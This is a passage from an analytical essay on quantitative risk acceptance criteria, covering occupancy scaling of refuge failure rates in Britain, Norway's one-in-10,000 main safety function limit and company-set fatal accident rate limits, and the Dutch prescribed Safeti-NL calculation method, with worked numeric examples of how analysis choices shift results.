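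However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. Vinnem notes in the 2023 paper that nobody can build a helicopter with a spare main gearbox or rotor, whereas a company could fit an unattended platform with more protection and may leave it out because of the cost. The people who maintain these platforms may also be more like the pilots than the passengers. Vinnem objects that visiting one unattended platform after another could become somebody's main job, and the companies' reasoning would then expose that person to the higher risk all the time. He thinks people at work should be equally well protected however long they stay.

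A better argument for the companies is that leaving a platform unattended removes most of the exposure, which probably does more for safety than many refinements to a staffed one. Extra safety equipment also needs maintenance, which adds hours aboard. If a new fire-fighting system halved the risk per hour aboard but doubled the hours people had to spend there, their yearly risk would stay the same. This is a good reason to judge the design by visitors' total risk across all the platforms they work on, but it does not justify multiplying the refuge's failure frequency by occupancy and comparing the product with a limit meant for the unscaled figure.

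In *Assessment of risk tolerance for future autonomous offshore installations*, Vinnem (2021) compared the risk to personnel on a hypothetical unattended production platform under three levels of safety systems. He concluded that no applicable criteria existed for such platforms and that those for staffed platforms did not suit them. In his report to the regulator, he is more hopeful about the limits on natural loads and main safety functions, which he thinks could protect visiting crews if the authorities insisted on one interpretation, roughly as HSE did for the TRIF.

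### Norwegian rules without an occupancy factor

The Norwegian regulator has dealt with some of this through rules about equipment and scope. *Bruk av SOV/W2W på norsk sokkel* (Etterlid, 2024), a talk by one of the regulator's chief engineers, describes 2019 rules that let workers on simpler platforms live aboard a gangway ship. The ship must meet technical requirements for its crane, gangway, positioning and stability, and operators need the regulator's consent to make such ships part of how they run the platform. The ship and the platform count as a single unit for risk purposes while the gangway connects them.

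That last rule prevents another way of lowering the calculated risk. Oseberg H has no emergency quarters, so people in trouble would presumably head for the ship. An analysis of the platform alone could leave out the chance that the ship drifts off or the gangway fails, and so produce a lower figure without changing any probability. The gangway is a real hazard, and an incident at the Hod B platform in August 2023 gave the company grounds to redesign the bumper on the gangway it was trying out. On the planned Fenris, Munin and Hugin B platforms, the ship is to stay connected whenever people are aboard, and Etterlid says the regulator is paying particular attention to the single-unit requirement.

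Companies can also test the boundaries of rules like these. In 2023 the regulator refused an application for an exemption from the regulations to use a gangway ship at Sleipner B. The platform did not qualify as a "simple" installation, because the operator still needed its living quarters and planned to use them in the winter months when the ship was away. But the operator had to ask openly for the exemption, and the regulator could refuse it without first finding a multiplication in a risk analysis.

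Numbers are also of limited use when a company first decides to build an unattended platform. In *Risikoakseptkriterier*, a report to the Norwegian regulator, Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) use the choice of an unattended platform with a gangway ship as an example of a feasibility study. Knowledge is weak at that stage, so analysts make rough, mostly qualitative comparisons, and Aven and colleagues say that an acceptable solution need not be defined by a numeric criterion. Criteria such as one in 10,000 are commonly introduced at the next stage, when engineers work out the design. By then the company has committed to a sparsely equipped platform, and correcting a design that fails them costs more.

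### How much the British finding proves

HSE had read the safety cases and had no obvious reason to invent a fault in them, but readers can't tell from its circular how common the practice was. The circular replaced an earlier one, number 117, and is still on HSE's list of offshore circulars. The problem may have persisted, but it is equally possible that HSE updated the references after the 2005 regulations and saw no reason to withdraw the advice.

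HSE says only that scaling "can have the effect of masking" an intolerable result, not that operators intended this. It could be an innocent mistake, since the same analyst has to allow for occupancy when calculating individual risk and could wrongly apply the factor to the TRIF as well. HSE could have partly separated mistakes from manipulation by checking which operators scaled the TRIF. If they did so whether or not it already met the limit, a mistaken convention is the likelier explanation. If they did so mainly when the unscaled figure was too high, it would be hard to believe that they hadn't noticed the benefit.

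The limit gave an operator at 2 in 1,000 a reason to prefer the scaled figure, because the unscaled one could lead to an expensive review of the refuge. The limit also made the scaling fairly easy to catch. A safety case that reports individual risk has to include how much time people spend aboard, so an inspector who suspects scaling can divide the TRIF by that fraction and compare the result with 1 in 1,000.

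According to Vinnem, the companies in Norway based their reasoning on what the limits should mean, and they could present it to the regulator without misreporting anything. If the regulator had agreed that short visits justify weaker protection, multiplying risk by occupancy could have become an approved method, but the crew looking after ten platforms would have been no safer.

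## Norway's one-in-10,000 limit for main safety functions

The Norwegian argument over short visits involves the limit that Vinnem called the strictest for new platforms. Abrahamsen and colleagues write that this limit influences decisions while engineers are developing a design, whereas the limits on personal risk hardly ever do.

In a 2014 talk cited by Abrahamsen and colleagues, Odd Tveit traced the one-in-10,000 figure to the hundred-year wave and the 10,000-year wave, two concepts that the classification society Veritas (now DNV) had introduced to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, the regulator at the time. In 1980 the *Alexander Kielland*, a floating platform converted into living quarters, lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. The Directorate issued its first guideline on evaluating platform safety in September 1981. It required the yearly probability of losing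 a main safety function to be below one in 10,000 for each of nine types of accident, and below one in 1,000 in total. Cox (1990) gives the guideline's title as *Guidelines for Safety Evaluation of Platform Conceptual Design*, which suggests that the Directorate meant companies to do the calculation while they could still change the design.

Aarstad (1990) explains why a regulator might prefer such a limit to detailed instructions. Every platform is different, so regulations should state safety objectives and leave the technical solutions open, which also makes room for new technology. The drawback is that the company also has a good deal of choice in how it demonstrates that it has met the objective.

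### The rule in force today

Havtil's *Forskrift om utforming og utrustning av innretninger med mer i petroleumsvirksomheten (innretningsforskriften)*, the design regulations that Norway's present offshore safety regulator last amended in December 2025, list five main safety functions that must survive an accident:

- preventing escalation that would injure people outside the fire area
- the strength of the main structure, until everyone has left
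- protection of the rooms from which the crew fights the accident, until everyone has left
- protection of the platform's safe areas, until everyone has left
- at least one escape route from every place where people may be, until they have reached a safe area and rescue is complete.

Under Havtil's *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance*, accidental and environmental loads with an "annual likelihood greater than or equal to 1x10-4" must not cause the loss of any of these functions. A load can be the pressure of an explosion, the heat of a fire or the impact of a ship. For an explosion, the analyst estimates the pressure expected on the platform once in 10,000 years, and the walls and structures that the safety functions depend on must withstand at least that pressure. Engineers may design for more, and under the regulations they must consider the general requirement for robust solutions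 when they decide. § 11 does not include the old total of one in 1,000.

Havtil also bars analysts from making the convenient assumption that fire water will weaken a fire or an explosion. Fire walls that hydrocarbon fires could reach must withstand the worst process fire, however rare it is. Abrahamsen and colleagues note that this worst-case approach is hard to extend to explosions, because in many areas no practical design could survive every physically possible explosion.

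The probability therefore matters most for explosions, where the evidence is also weaker than for waves. Engineers have long records of waves, although climate change makes those records a less reliable guide to the future. For explosions, engineers depend on computer models developed from experiments.

### Why the types of accident matter

Nine accident types that each meet the 1981 limit cannot together exceed the limit on the total, since nine times one in 10,000 is 9 in 10,000. The total limit could matter only if the analyst counted accidents outside the nine types. A platform with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 for each type would have passed with 8.1 in 10,000 overall, or about a 2% chance of losing a main safety function in 25 years. That is not far from the British limit for losing the refuge, although the Norwegian limit of one in 10,000 looks ten times as strict.

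Applying the limit to each type of accident separately also makes the result depend on how the analyst groups accidents. Suppose fires in the processing equipment would disable a safety function 0.8 times in 10,000 years, and fires from the pipelines 0.7 times. Both pass if the analyst treats them as separate types, but if the analyst groups them as "fires", the total is 1.5 times in 10,000 years and the platform fails.

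Even a fixed list of types leaves borderline cases. Cox writes that analysts typically define several hundred initiating events for a platform, and they have to assign each one to a type. A ship that hits a pipeline and starts a fire could count as a collision or as a fire. Suppose such events contribute 0.1 in 10,000, other fires 0.95 and other collisions 0.6. The platform fails if the events count as fires, which then total 1.05, but passes if they count as collisions, which then total 0.7.

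Separate limits for each type of accident let teams design protections independently. A blast wall doesn't protect against ship collisions, so the team designing it shouldn't have to wait for the collision study to learn what it must withstand. Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge that large projects with many suppliers have to divide up the work in some such way. Analysts could group accidents so that each type meets its limit, but a reviewer can guard against this by adding up the frequencies of all the types, because moving an accident from one type to another doesn't change the total.

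### Disputes over "loss" and "probability"

Havtil requires the main safety functions to be defined unambiguously for each installation. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, these functions have no unambiguous and objective interpretation, which has caused a lot of argument.

Suppose smoke blocks the only escape route from a module 1.3 times in 10,000 years, but clears within ten minutes in more than half of these fires. The platform fails if any blockage counts as a loss, but passes if only blockages longer than ten minutes count, since these might occur 0.6 times in 10,000 years. Either definition could be reasonable, depending on whether people can wait safely in the module. But a company that chooses the definition after seeing both results has a reason to prefer the one that passes. Havtil narrows the choice by recommending that companies assess whether a function is lost using an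 annex of NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian industry's standard for risk analysis.

Abrahamsen and colleagues add that nobody has made clear what a probability of one in 10,000 means. It could be a frequency, so that among 10,000 similar platforms about one a year would lose the function. It could also be how likely the analyst thinks the loss is, given what they know. The first reading assumes a true value that the analysis can get wrong. Under the second, two analysts who know different things can give different figures without either making a mistake.

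Ersdal's presentation from the regulator, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*, takes the second view and describes such figures as knowledge-based, "not objective". Ersdal expects different teams to agree on well-known types of platform. For newer concepts, such as platforms that crews reach from a gangway ship, the teams would agree only if somebody restricted their methods and data. This makes manipulation harder to prove, because a reviewer cannot simply show that a figure is wrong.

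### Six risers pass and seven fail

Abrahamsen and colleagues use risers, the pipes that carry oil or gas between the seabed and the platform, to illustrate the problem. If a riser leaks, the oil or gas may burn on the sea below and heat the other risers until they fail too. A company has to decide whether to install passive fire protection, such as an insulating coating, on the risers.

The analyst calculates how often a leak from one riser would cost the platform a main safety function, and multiplies by the number of risers. In their example the platform passes with six unprotected risers and fails with seven. They give no frequencies, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose that a riser leaks once in 2,000 years, that the leak ignites with probability 0.15 and that the fire disables a safety function with probability 0.2. The frequency for each riser is

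0.0005 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.000015 a year, or 1.5 in 100,000.

Six risers give 0.9 in 10,000 and seven give 1.05 in 10,000. The rule for this platform is therefore "protect the risers if there are seven or more", although nobody has written it down. The number of risers at which protection becomes necessary changes with the analyst's estimate:

| Calculated frequency for each riser | Largest number that passes without protection |
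| --- | --- |
| 0.75 in 100,000 | 13 |
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 7 |
| 1.5 in 100,000 | 6 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3 |

If an analyst lowers the ignition probability from 0.15 to 0.14, the calculated risk per riser falls to 1.4 in 100,000, and the platform with seven risers no longer needs the coating. An error of a factor of two, which would not be unusual in a QRA, moves the cut-off to three risers or thirteen, depending on its direction.

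Abrahamsen and colleagues think managers should be answering two different questions. The first is whether it is acceptable that some fires could spread to other risers and keep people from reaching the lifeboats in time. The second is whether, if this is sometimes acceptable, it makes sense for the installation of protection to depend on the number of risers. Managers who cannot follow the calculation leave both questions to the analyst, and the decision is in effect "delegated" to the assumptions and the choice of method. This can happen even when the analyst is honest. It also makes manipulation easier, because a manager who doesn't know that the coating depends on an ignition probability will not ask why that probability changed.

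It is reasonable to consider the number of risers, since each one adds another possible leak. But coating a single riser reduces risk by roughly as much on a platform with six as on one with seven, so it is odd that the company would coat all of them in one case and none in the other. Norwegian law requires companies to reduce risk further even when they meet the limit, but according to Abrahamsen and colleagues, they often start looking for further measures only after calculating the risk, when design changes have become expensive.

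Counting possible leaks can also discourage designers from adding useful equipment. Extra shut-off valves raise the calculated leak frequency because each valve could leak. But they can also simplify maintenance, so that workers have fewer steps to do in the right order to avoid a leak. Abrahamsen and colleagues say this benefit gets little attention when results are compared with criteria. A designer might leave out the valves to improve the result, which could make the platform worse even though the analysis is honest.

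### Consultants, contractors and operators

Usually, a consultancy calculates the risk, an engineering contractor designs the platform, and an operator will own and run it. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe consultants sending their analyses for approval first to the contractor and then to the operator. The contractor therefore checks an analysis of its own design.

The consultants have to settle their assumptions long before they deliver results, and by the time the operator receives the analysis, the project team has sometimes already made the decisions it was supposed to inform. A working group of the Norwegian oil and gas industry association complained about this in 2015. It partly blamed the models, which had become so detailed that they required information nobody had when the important choices came up. The analyses then served mainly to verify a finished design.

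Abrahamsen and colleagues do not report that anyone altered an analysis for this reason, but the incentive is easy to see. If engineers get a result of 1.05 in 10,000 while the platform is still a drawing, they can move a wall. Once the contractor has ordered the steel, moving the wall may delay the whole project, while reassessing the ignition probability takes a consultant a few weeks. Explosion analyses may be especially likely to show a problem late in the project, because early models leave out small pipework.

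Abrahamsen and colleagues say that specialists, for example in explosion safety, now join the design team more often, and that both analysts and project managers find the specialists' advice more useful as a result. Analysts who help design a platform may be less willing to conclude that it fails to meet the risk limit, but if they can change the design early, they also have less need to adjust the results later.

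### How safety engineers use the limit

The same slow process can make designs safer. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe a conflict within projects, where managers want to finish on time and within budget, and their responsibility ends before the platform starts operating. Safety engineers who want a stronger design can warn them that a weaker one might exceed the one-in-10,000 limit when the explosion analysis is finished. Nobody knows the result yet, so the managers have to take the warning seriously.

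This is good evidence against the strongest version of the manipulation charge. If everyone in a project believed a consultant could always get the result below the limit, the warning would be useless. The evidence also comes from authors who are generally critical of numeric criteria and had little reason to invent a point in favour of them. But it is a general account of their experience, without named projects, so it doesn't show how often the warning works.

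Abrahamsen and colleagues also describe the opposite effect. Early Norwegian designers had less experience and computing power, and often made platforms stronger than they needed to be. Now that companies have years of experience and detailed analyses, Abrahamsen and colleagues expect pressure to use the analyses and the criteria to justify less extra strength in future platforms. They ask whether anyone would build Troll A, a large gas platform, as robustly today. An accurate analysis that puts a platform well below the limit would be enough to justify such a reduction, without any manipulation.

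### Two talks at the regulator's seminar

In November 2021 the regulator held a seminar on the use of risk acceptance criteria, where people from the industry could describe how they worked. Samdal, a safety adviser at the oil company Equinor, came closest to admitting that analysts worked towards the limit. In *Tilnærming til akseptkriterier i prosjekter og drift. Utvikling og standardisering*, Samdal described the traditional attitude as black-and-white thinking with little awareness of uncertainty. According to Samdal, people saw the work as "playing with numbers" to reach the target.

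This is a frank description from inside a company that has to meet the limit, but it gives no example of an altered analysis, and "playing with numbers" could also describe calculations that people considered pointless. Samdal was contrasting old habits with better new ones, and so had a reason to make the old ones sound bad. Another slide, about 35 to 40 years of explosion modelling, describes the professional community as "self-regulating". On its own, the phrase could mean that specialists correct one another's mistakes or that they adjust their methods until the results are acceptable.

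Haugen (2021), in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia*, did not say whether he knew of any adjusted analyses. He was a professor and a chief adviser at the consultancy Safetec, so he could well have heard of some, but he was speaking in front of the regulator and potential clients. His main point was that it is hard to find out whether the criteria work. He said safety had improved greatly in forty years, but so many things had changed at once that nobody could isolate the effect of the limits.

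Haugen also suspected that critics were blaming the criteria for general weaknesses in risk management. Some evidence from platforms already in operation supports him. Abrahamsen and colleagues summarise a study of 16 incidents between 2008 and 2015 in which 53 safety barriers failed. For 39 of them, the people involved had identified the possible failure beforehand and judged the risk low enough to carry on. These decisions usually involve qualitative criteria, such as the coloured zones of a risk matrix, so people can evidently be too optimistic even without a numeric limit to meet. The study covered only incidents, though, so it left out the occasions when people made the same judgement and nothing went wrong.

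Haugen suggested treating the distance from the limit as a partial measure of how robust a decision is. A manager who applied this to the riser example would see that six and seven risers are almost equally close to the limit, and might ask what the analyst had assumed in both cases. Haugen also thought that Norwegian companies had a strong financial reason to take safety seriously, because the authorities could hold a poor record against them when awarding new licences. He worried that this would matter less as companies lost interest in new exploration, and asked whether it was wise to remove requirements then.

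Samdal described a different response, a joint industry project called RISP that developed standard methods for familiar designs. Under these methods, engineers set the accidental loads early and keep them unless the design changes significantly. The project group believed that the methods led to solutions that at least met the one-in-10,000 requirement, so a company using them would not have to show this again with a detailed calculation for each platform. Without a calculated result arriving late in the design, most of the temptation to adjust it disappears. The company still has to show that the standard method suits its platform, and may be tempted to overlook unusual features. The project group therefore proposed a more thorough search for such features at the start of a project.

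## Norwegian fatal accident rate limits that companies set themselves

Norway's regulator sets the one-in-10,000 limit for main safety functions, but companies set the limits on risk to the people aboard. A 1991 Petroleum Directorate regulation required each field's operator to adopt its own safety objectives and risk acceptance criteria. Vinnem writes that this requirement has hardly changed in practice, although the directorate's fourteen sets of regulations were reduced to four in 2001. Operators must have criteria for everyone on the installation, for especially exposed groups of workers, for the loss of main safety functions, for acute pollution and for harm to third parties. According to Vinnem, no other industrialised country so explicitly requires offshore companies to develop criteria, though Ghana and some other developing countries have copied the rule.

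Companies set their own limits because of what Norwegians call the internal control principle. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) describes the operator as fully responsible for identifying the hazards and seeing that they are controlled. Many people in the industry concluded that the authorities could require a company to have a limit but could not tell it how much risk to tolerate.

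### What the companies chose

Nearly all operators of production installations set the same fatal accident rate (FAR) limit of 10 for the average risk to everyone aboard. For the most exposed group, most chose 20 and one chose 25. Vinnem reported in 2021 that no company had changed its limit for the whole crew in more than 20 years. Abrahamsen and colleagues say that companies typically base the level on earlier practice, which would explain why so many use the same round number.

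For a worker who spends 2,920 hours a year offshore, a FAR of 20 means an individual risk of 5.8 in 10,000 a year, and a FAR of 25 means 7.3 in 10,000. Even the highest Norwegian limit is therefore somewhat stricter than the British upper limit of one in 1,000.

The second limit is needed because a platform's average FAR can be low even when one job is dangerous. In an invented example, ten drillers have a FAR of 40 and the other ninety people aboard have a FAR of 5. The average is 8.5, so the platform meets the first limit. The drillers exceed the second limit unless the analyst groups them with twenty maintenance workers, which lowers the group's FAR to 16.7. A company would seldom need to regroup workers this way, because real platforms are far below both limits.

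### Deaths at the limit and deaths in practice

At a FAR of 10, the expected number of deaths in the 55.5 million hours that people spent on Norwegian production installations in 2020 is

10 × 55,500,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 5.55, or about 5.6 a year.

Vinnem mistakenly writes that the companies' limit corresponds to about one death every second year, which would mean a FAR of 0.9. The error weakens his own argument, because the limit allows about ten times as many deaths as his readers would think. It reached the final version of his report even though several specialists, including some at the regulator, commented on drafts. It would probably have been harder to miss in a number that people used to make decisions.

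Production installations had two fatal accidents between 2001 and 2020, the later one at Oseberg B in 2009. A FAR of 10 would have meant 111 deaths over that period, assuming the same number of hours each year as in 2020. Thirteen people died on production installations in the twenty years before 2001.

Newer figures make the limit look looser still. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the regulator's yearly report on risk levels, records no fatal accidents in its area of responsibility offshore in 2025. The last one was in 2017, when a man fell overboard during maintenance on a mobile unit. Havtil counts deaths per 100 million working hours and combines production installations with mobile units such as drilling rigs. Halving its rates allows for an equal number of hours off duty, which makes them roughly comparable with the companies' limit:

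| Period | Deaths per 100 million working hours | Deaths per 100 million hours aboard | How many times higher a FAR of 10 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–1999 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 6 |
| 2000–2009 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 2014–2025 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50 |

From 1990 to 2025, 16 people died in 1,307 million working hours. A FAR of 10 would have meant about 261 deaths.

Counting deaths exaggerates the gap, however, because disasters are rare and may not have happened yet. Vinnem's predicted FAR of just over 1 for production installations is several times the recent death rate because it includes an allowance for major accidents. Both figures can be right. For example, an accident that killed 50 people on average once a century would add 0.5 deaths a year, or 0.9 to the FAR at 2020 levels of activity, but there would be about a 70% chance of none in 35 years.

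The same reasoning does not justify a FAR of 10. For the rate to be that high, a disaster of this size would have to happen about every nine years, and the chance of going 35 years without one would be only 2%. Yet Vinnem wrote in 2021 that no major accident had killed anyone on a Norwegian installation for more than 35 years, excluding helicopter crashes. On the cautious estimate, the limit is therefore about ten times the actual rate, and Vinnem adds that even the worldwide average is closer to 1 than to 10.

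### Nothing to gain from adjusting the analysis

A platform with a calculated FAR of 1.1 would still pass if the true value were twice as high, so comparing the result with the limit is a formality.

A generous limit can also suit the authorities. Abrahamsen and colleagues mention experience from other fields in which inspectors found numeric criteria convenient because they could simply point out that a company had met them. This undermines the argument that a number lets outsiders hold a company to account. An outsider can check that a fatal accident rate of 1.1 is below a limit of 10, but learns very little from this, since a platform would have to be about nine times as dangerous as an ordinary one before it exceeded the limit.

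In slides for the regulator's 2021 seminar, Vinnem describes the QRA for the Statfjord A platform, published in May 1980, as the first in the world for a petroleum installation. It took between 8,000 and 10,000 hours and reached conclusions about risk-reducing measures without using tolerability limits. Such a large, pioneering study may not be typical of what analysts would do today if they had no limits, but it shows that they can give useful advice without them.

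A loose limit also allows other kinds of misrepresentation. Vinnem knows of a few decisions that companies probably made for economic reasons but presented as decisions about risk. He does not identify the decisions or say which criteria applied, so they do not show whether a stricter limit would have helped. But they suggest that a company may want a risk analysis to support a choice it has already made, even when the platform easily meets the criteria.

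### Self-interest in the choice of limit

Companies have a more obvious interest in where the limit is set. Vinnem assumes that they keep it high to stay flexible. A company may want to use an unconventional platform that protects people less well than today's designs, or where equal protection would cost too much. A lower limit could rule out such a platform, while the present limit places no burden on the company.

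Abrahamsen and colleagues find few or no examples of operators tightening their criteria as safety improved. They think doing so would be odd, because tightening a limit in advance commits a company to spending whatever is needed to meet it, without knowing how much that will be. They add that this does not mean companies are indifferent to safety.

The companies report their limits and results openly, and they did not necessarily intend to set a limit ten times too high. In the 1990s the limit was about six times the observed death rate, and much of the later increase in that ratio occurred because safety improved while the limit stayed the same.

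If the companies had lowered the limit in proportion to Havtil's death rates, which fell from 3.3 in the 1990s to 0.4 in the latest period, it would now be a FAR of 1.2, almost the same as the predicted average for production installations. Some ordinary platforms would probably exceed it, and their operators would have to improve them, argue for an exception or re-examine the analysis.

The slack matters most for unconventional platforms. Vinnem's slides cite a case study of an unmanned production platform with nine times the individual risk from process accidents, such as fires and explosions in oil and gas equipment, presumably compared with a conventional platform. Even if every other risk aboard also rose ninefold, a FAR of 1.1 would become 9.9, which would still meet the limit for the whole crew. A company that wanted to build it could truthfully say that the platform met the same criterion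 as all its other platforms.

Other Norwegian rules reduce the damage such a generous limit might do. Vinnem cites the requirements for free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity and for extensive firewater systems, which a company cannot avoid by presenting a favourable risk analysis. Together with the limit for main safety functions, these requirements probably do much more than the FAR limits to keep an ordinary platform safe.

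### The case for letting the authorities decide

Abrahamsen and Aven argue that if a country uses risk acceptance criteria, its authorities should set them. They start from expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. A company and society can agree on all the probabilities and still reach different decisions, because they bear different losses.

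Economists call a cost that falls on somebody else a negative externality, such as when a factory's pollution harms its neighbours' health and makes other businesses less productive. An offshore accident can have similar effects. For example, a safety measure might cost 40 million kroner and reduce the probability of a disaster over the platform's life by one in 1,000. If the disaster would cost society 60 billion kroner, the measure saves 60 million on average and is worth buying. But if the company would bear only half of that loss, its own average saving is 30 million, which is less than the measure costs, so it has a financial reason to refuse.

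A simple model shows how this affects the level of risk that each side prefers. Let the probability of a disaster fall as a company spends more on safety, with diminishing returns:

*p* = *p*₀e^(−*x*/*k*),

where *x* is the amount spent, *p*₀ is the probability with no spending and *k* is the extra spending that reduces the probability by 63%. Someone who would lose an amount *C* in the disaster wants to make *x* + *pC* as small as possible. The best choice is to keep spending until *p* = *k*/*C*. If society would lose *L* and the company bears a share *s* of this, society prefers a probability of *k*/*L* and the company prefers *k*/(*sL*). A company that bears half the loss therefore prefers twice the probability, and one that bears a fifth prefers five times the probability.

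Vinnem's example of the Barents Sea shows that some of the losses may fall on other oil companies. He thinks a serious blowout there could lead politicians to restrict the whole industry or even close it down within a few years. Stricter limits on pollution risk in the north would therefore be in the industry's interest, but the companies have not proposed them. A company that set itself a stricter limit would have to pay for it, but would share much of the benefit with the other companies.

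The externality argument explains why a company might prefer a looser limit than society does, but it does not fully explain a FAR limit of 10. In the model, a company that bears too little of the loss runs a more dangerous platform. But Norwegian companies run platforms with a predicted FAR of about 1, far below the limit. Vinnem's explanation, that companies want to keep their options open, fits this better. Either motive is a reason not to let a company set the limit alone.

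### Would a regulator choose a stricter limit?

Abrahamsen and Aven conclude that if risk acceptance criteria are used, regulators should set them rather than companies. In their 2020 evaluation with four colleagues, they were doubtful that criteria are a good idea and also raised a difficulty with having regulators set them. A regulator that sets a number in advance cannot foresee everything the number will rule out. A strict limit might force companies to reject a design that is good overall, or to spend money that would have prevented more accidents elsewhere. A regulator that wants to avoid such results will choose a weak limit too.

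HSE's loose upper limits on individual risk give this objection some support, but Norway's one-in-10,000 limit shows that an authority can set a limit that affects designs. Vinnem also rejects the idea that the internal control principle prevents the authorities from setting limits on risk to people. Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection has already published limits from society's point of view for the activities it oversees.

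The regulator also knows much more than it did in 1991. From its own yearly reports and Vinnem's predictions, it could be fairly confident that conventional production platforms would have little trouble meeting a FAR limit of 5. Such a limit would therefore hardly improve them, although it would exclude the hypothetical platform at 9.9. A limit would have to be close to 1 to affect ordinary designs, and the objection is strong there because the regulator would need to know which platforms would fail and what it would cost to improve them. Most of that information would have to come from the companies that would pay for the improvements.

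A strict limit would also give companies a reason to adjust the analysis. A platform with a calculated FAR of 1.5, half of it from major accidents, could meet a limit of 1.2 if the company reduced the major-accident half by 40%. That half depends on the leak, ignition and explosion estimates that are hardest to check. Nobody could detect the change from the platform's own record, because with 100 people aboard at all times, a FAR of 1.5 means one death every 76 years on average, and a FAR of 1.2 means one every 95 years. A regulator that set a strict limit itself would therefore also need some control over how companies calculate the risk.

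## Dutch land-use limits with a prescribed calculation method

The Netherlands sets a strict legal limit on risk to people and prescribes how companies calculate that risk. An activity with dangerous substances, such as storing liquefied gas, may not expose nearby homes to a risk of accidental death above one in a million per year. Analysts must calculate this risk with a manual and a computer program named in the regulations, both managed by the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM).

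The limit applies to places, so the analyst calculates the chance that an accident would kill a person who stayed at a given spot all year, outdoors and unprotected. According to RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), this produces a higher figure than a calculation for an average resident, who is indoors 90% of the time. Because the method assumes constant presence, analysts cannot scale the risk by hours of presence, as some operators of unattended platforms did.

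The risk contour is the line around the site where the risk is exactly one in a million, and homes must be outside it. A smaller contour can benefit both a company that wants to expand and a municipality that wants to build, and sometimes that municipality also has to approve the calculation.

In the 1980s the government planned a second limit, of one in 100,000 a year for all activities together. RIVM says that authorities assumed nobody was exposed to more than ten sources and checked only the limit for each activity. Later regulations dropped the limit on total risk. A home that faces a yearly risk of 0.8 in a million from each of two activities therefore meets the limit, although its total risk is 1.6 in a million. As with the Norwegian accident types, compliance can depend on how activities are divided.

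### Five analyses of one imaginary plant

Dutch analysts already had detailed guidelines, known as the coloured books, before the government prescribed a single method. To test these guidelines, RIVM (2002) had participants analyse the same imaginary plant with five combinations of method and software. Every participant departed from the guidelines somewhere, because the software required it, because a rule seemed impractical or because they preferred another method on principle. The results differed by about a factor of ten. Such a difference could put contours hundreds of metres apart, according to RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2015), a later edition of the prescribed manual.

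None of the participants had a client waiting for a permit for the imaginary plant, so honest disagreement can produce a spread this large. But a company that knew which software gave low results could have chosen a consultant who used it. The consultant Pikaar (2006), in *Unificatie van methodiek risicoberekening*, noted that the program the government eventually selected often gave higher risks than its competitors. The benchmark doesn't show whether companies chose consultants this way, though RIVM did not expect the authorities to notice departures from the guidelines. RIVM thought further improvement would be difficult unless the guidelines became a legal requirement.

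The government chose Safeti-NL, a program from the company DNV, through a European tender and made it compulsory in 2008, along with a new manual. The environment ministry's *Wijziging Regeling risico's zware ongevallen 1999* (Ministerie van VROM, 2008) explains that different programs had regularly given different results for the same site. RIVM says another aim was to move arguments about the method from individual permit applications to the national level. Neither reason refers to manipulation, but a fixed method restricts dishonest and careless analysts equally.

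The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 2024, kept the limit and the prescribed method. The current rules also use "attention areas", which show where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people. RIVM's *Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid Module II* (2025) lists some activities for which the law sets a distance instead of requiring a calculation. Where a calculation is required, analysts have less freedom than before. Under the old rules, a local authority could accept different inputs for an unusual site, and the minister could approve a different method. According to RIVM, the current rules allow neither.

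### What the method fixes and what it leaves open

| Part of the calculation | What the method fixes | What the analyst enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | A yearly frequency for each type of equipment | The tanks, pumps and pipes on the site |
| Releases | A few standard scenarios; an atmospheric storage tank bursts, empties in ten minutes or leaks through a 10 mm hole | The substance, its quantity and the process conditions |
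| Spread and harm | The models, a release of at most 30 minutes and at most 20 seconds' exposure to heat | The position of the equipment, whether it is indoors, and any bund (a wall that contains spilled liquid) |
| Surroundings | Flat, empty land | The site boundary, the weather station and ignition sources on the site |

The prescribed frequency of catastrophic failure for a pressure vessel is one in a million a year, split equally between a sudden burst and a release of the whole contents in ten minutes. Three vessels close together have a combined frequency of three in a million a year. If smaller leaks are ignored, the one-in-a-million risk contour then runs where such a failure would kill an unprotected person with probability 1/3, since a third of three in a million is one in a million. With six vessels, it runs farther out, where the probability is 1/6.

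The analyst cannot lower the frequency for each vessel, but the company could report fewer vessels than it has. An inspector can check this by counting the vessels, which is much easier than deciding whether an ignition probability should be 0.04 or 0.05, as in the refuge calculations.

A declared quantity can matter a great deal at filling stations for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). In *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013) studied accidents in which an LPG road tanker bursts while unloading and its contents burn as a fireball. For a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres a year and is supplied by tankers without heat insulation, the contour is 50 metres from the filling point. If the probability of such a burst is 50% higher, the distance doubles to 100 metres.

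They use this example to criticise the method's precision, but it also applies to the figures a company supplies. The yearly probability depends on the number of deliveries, so a station that declared 1,000 cubic metres but sold 1,500, in deliveries of the usual size, would report a contour of 50 metres instead of about 100. Delivery records would show the difference.

Other declarations are harder to check. Pikaar describes a table of safety distances for chemical warehouses that applied only if the stored products contained no more than 1.5% nitrogen, because burning nitrogen compounds can release toxic gases. The authorities found this limit difficult to enforce. Unlike a storage tank, which is hard to hide, a warehouse's stock can change after the inspector leaves.

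The modelling also requires some judgement. RIVM acknowledges that the manual sometimes offers a choice and sometimes does not fully cover a particular site. The analyst must then choose an approach and justify it in the report.

### Evidence of uniformity and of adjusted inputs

For some accidents, users of the method can hardly reach different answers. Van Xanten and colleagues found that a user modelling the fireball could vary only the safety valve's pressure setting and the volume. They call the resulting consistency "artificially high" because it comes from a policy decision and is not evidence of how well anyone understands the accident.

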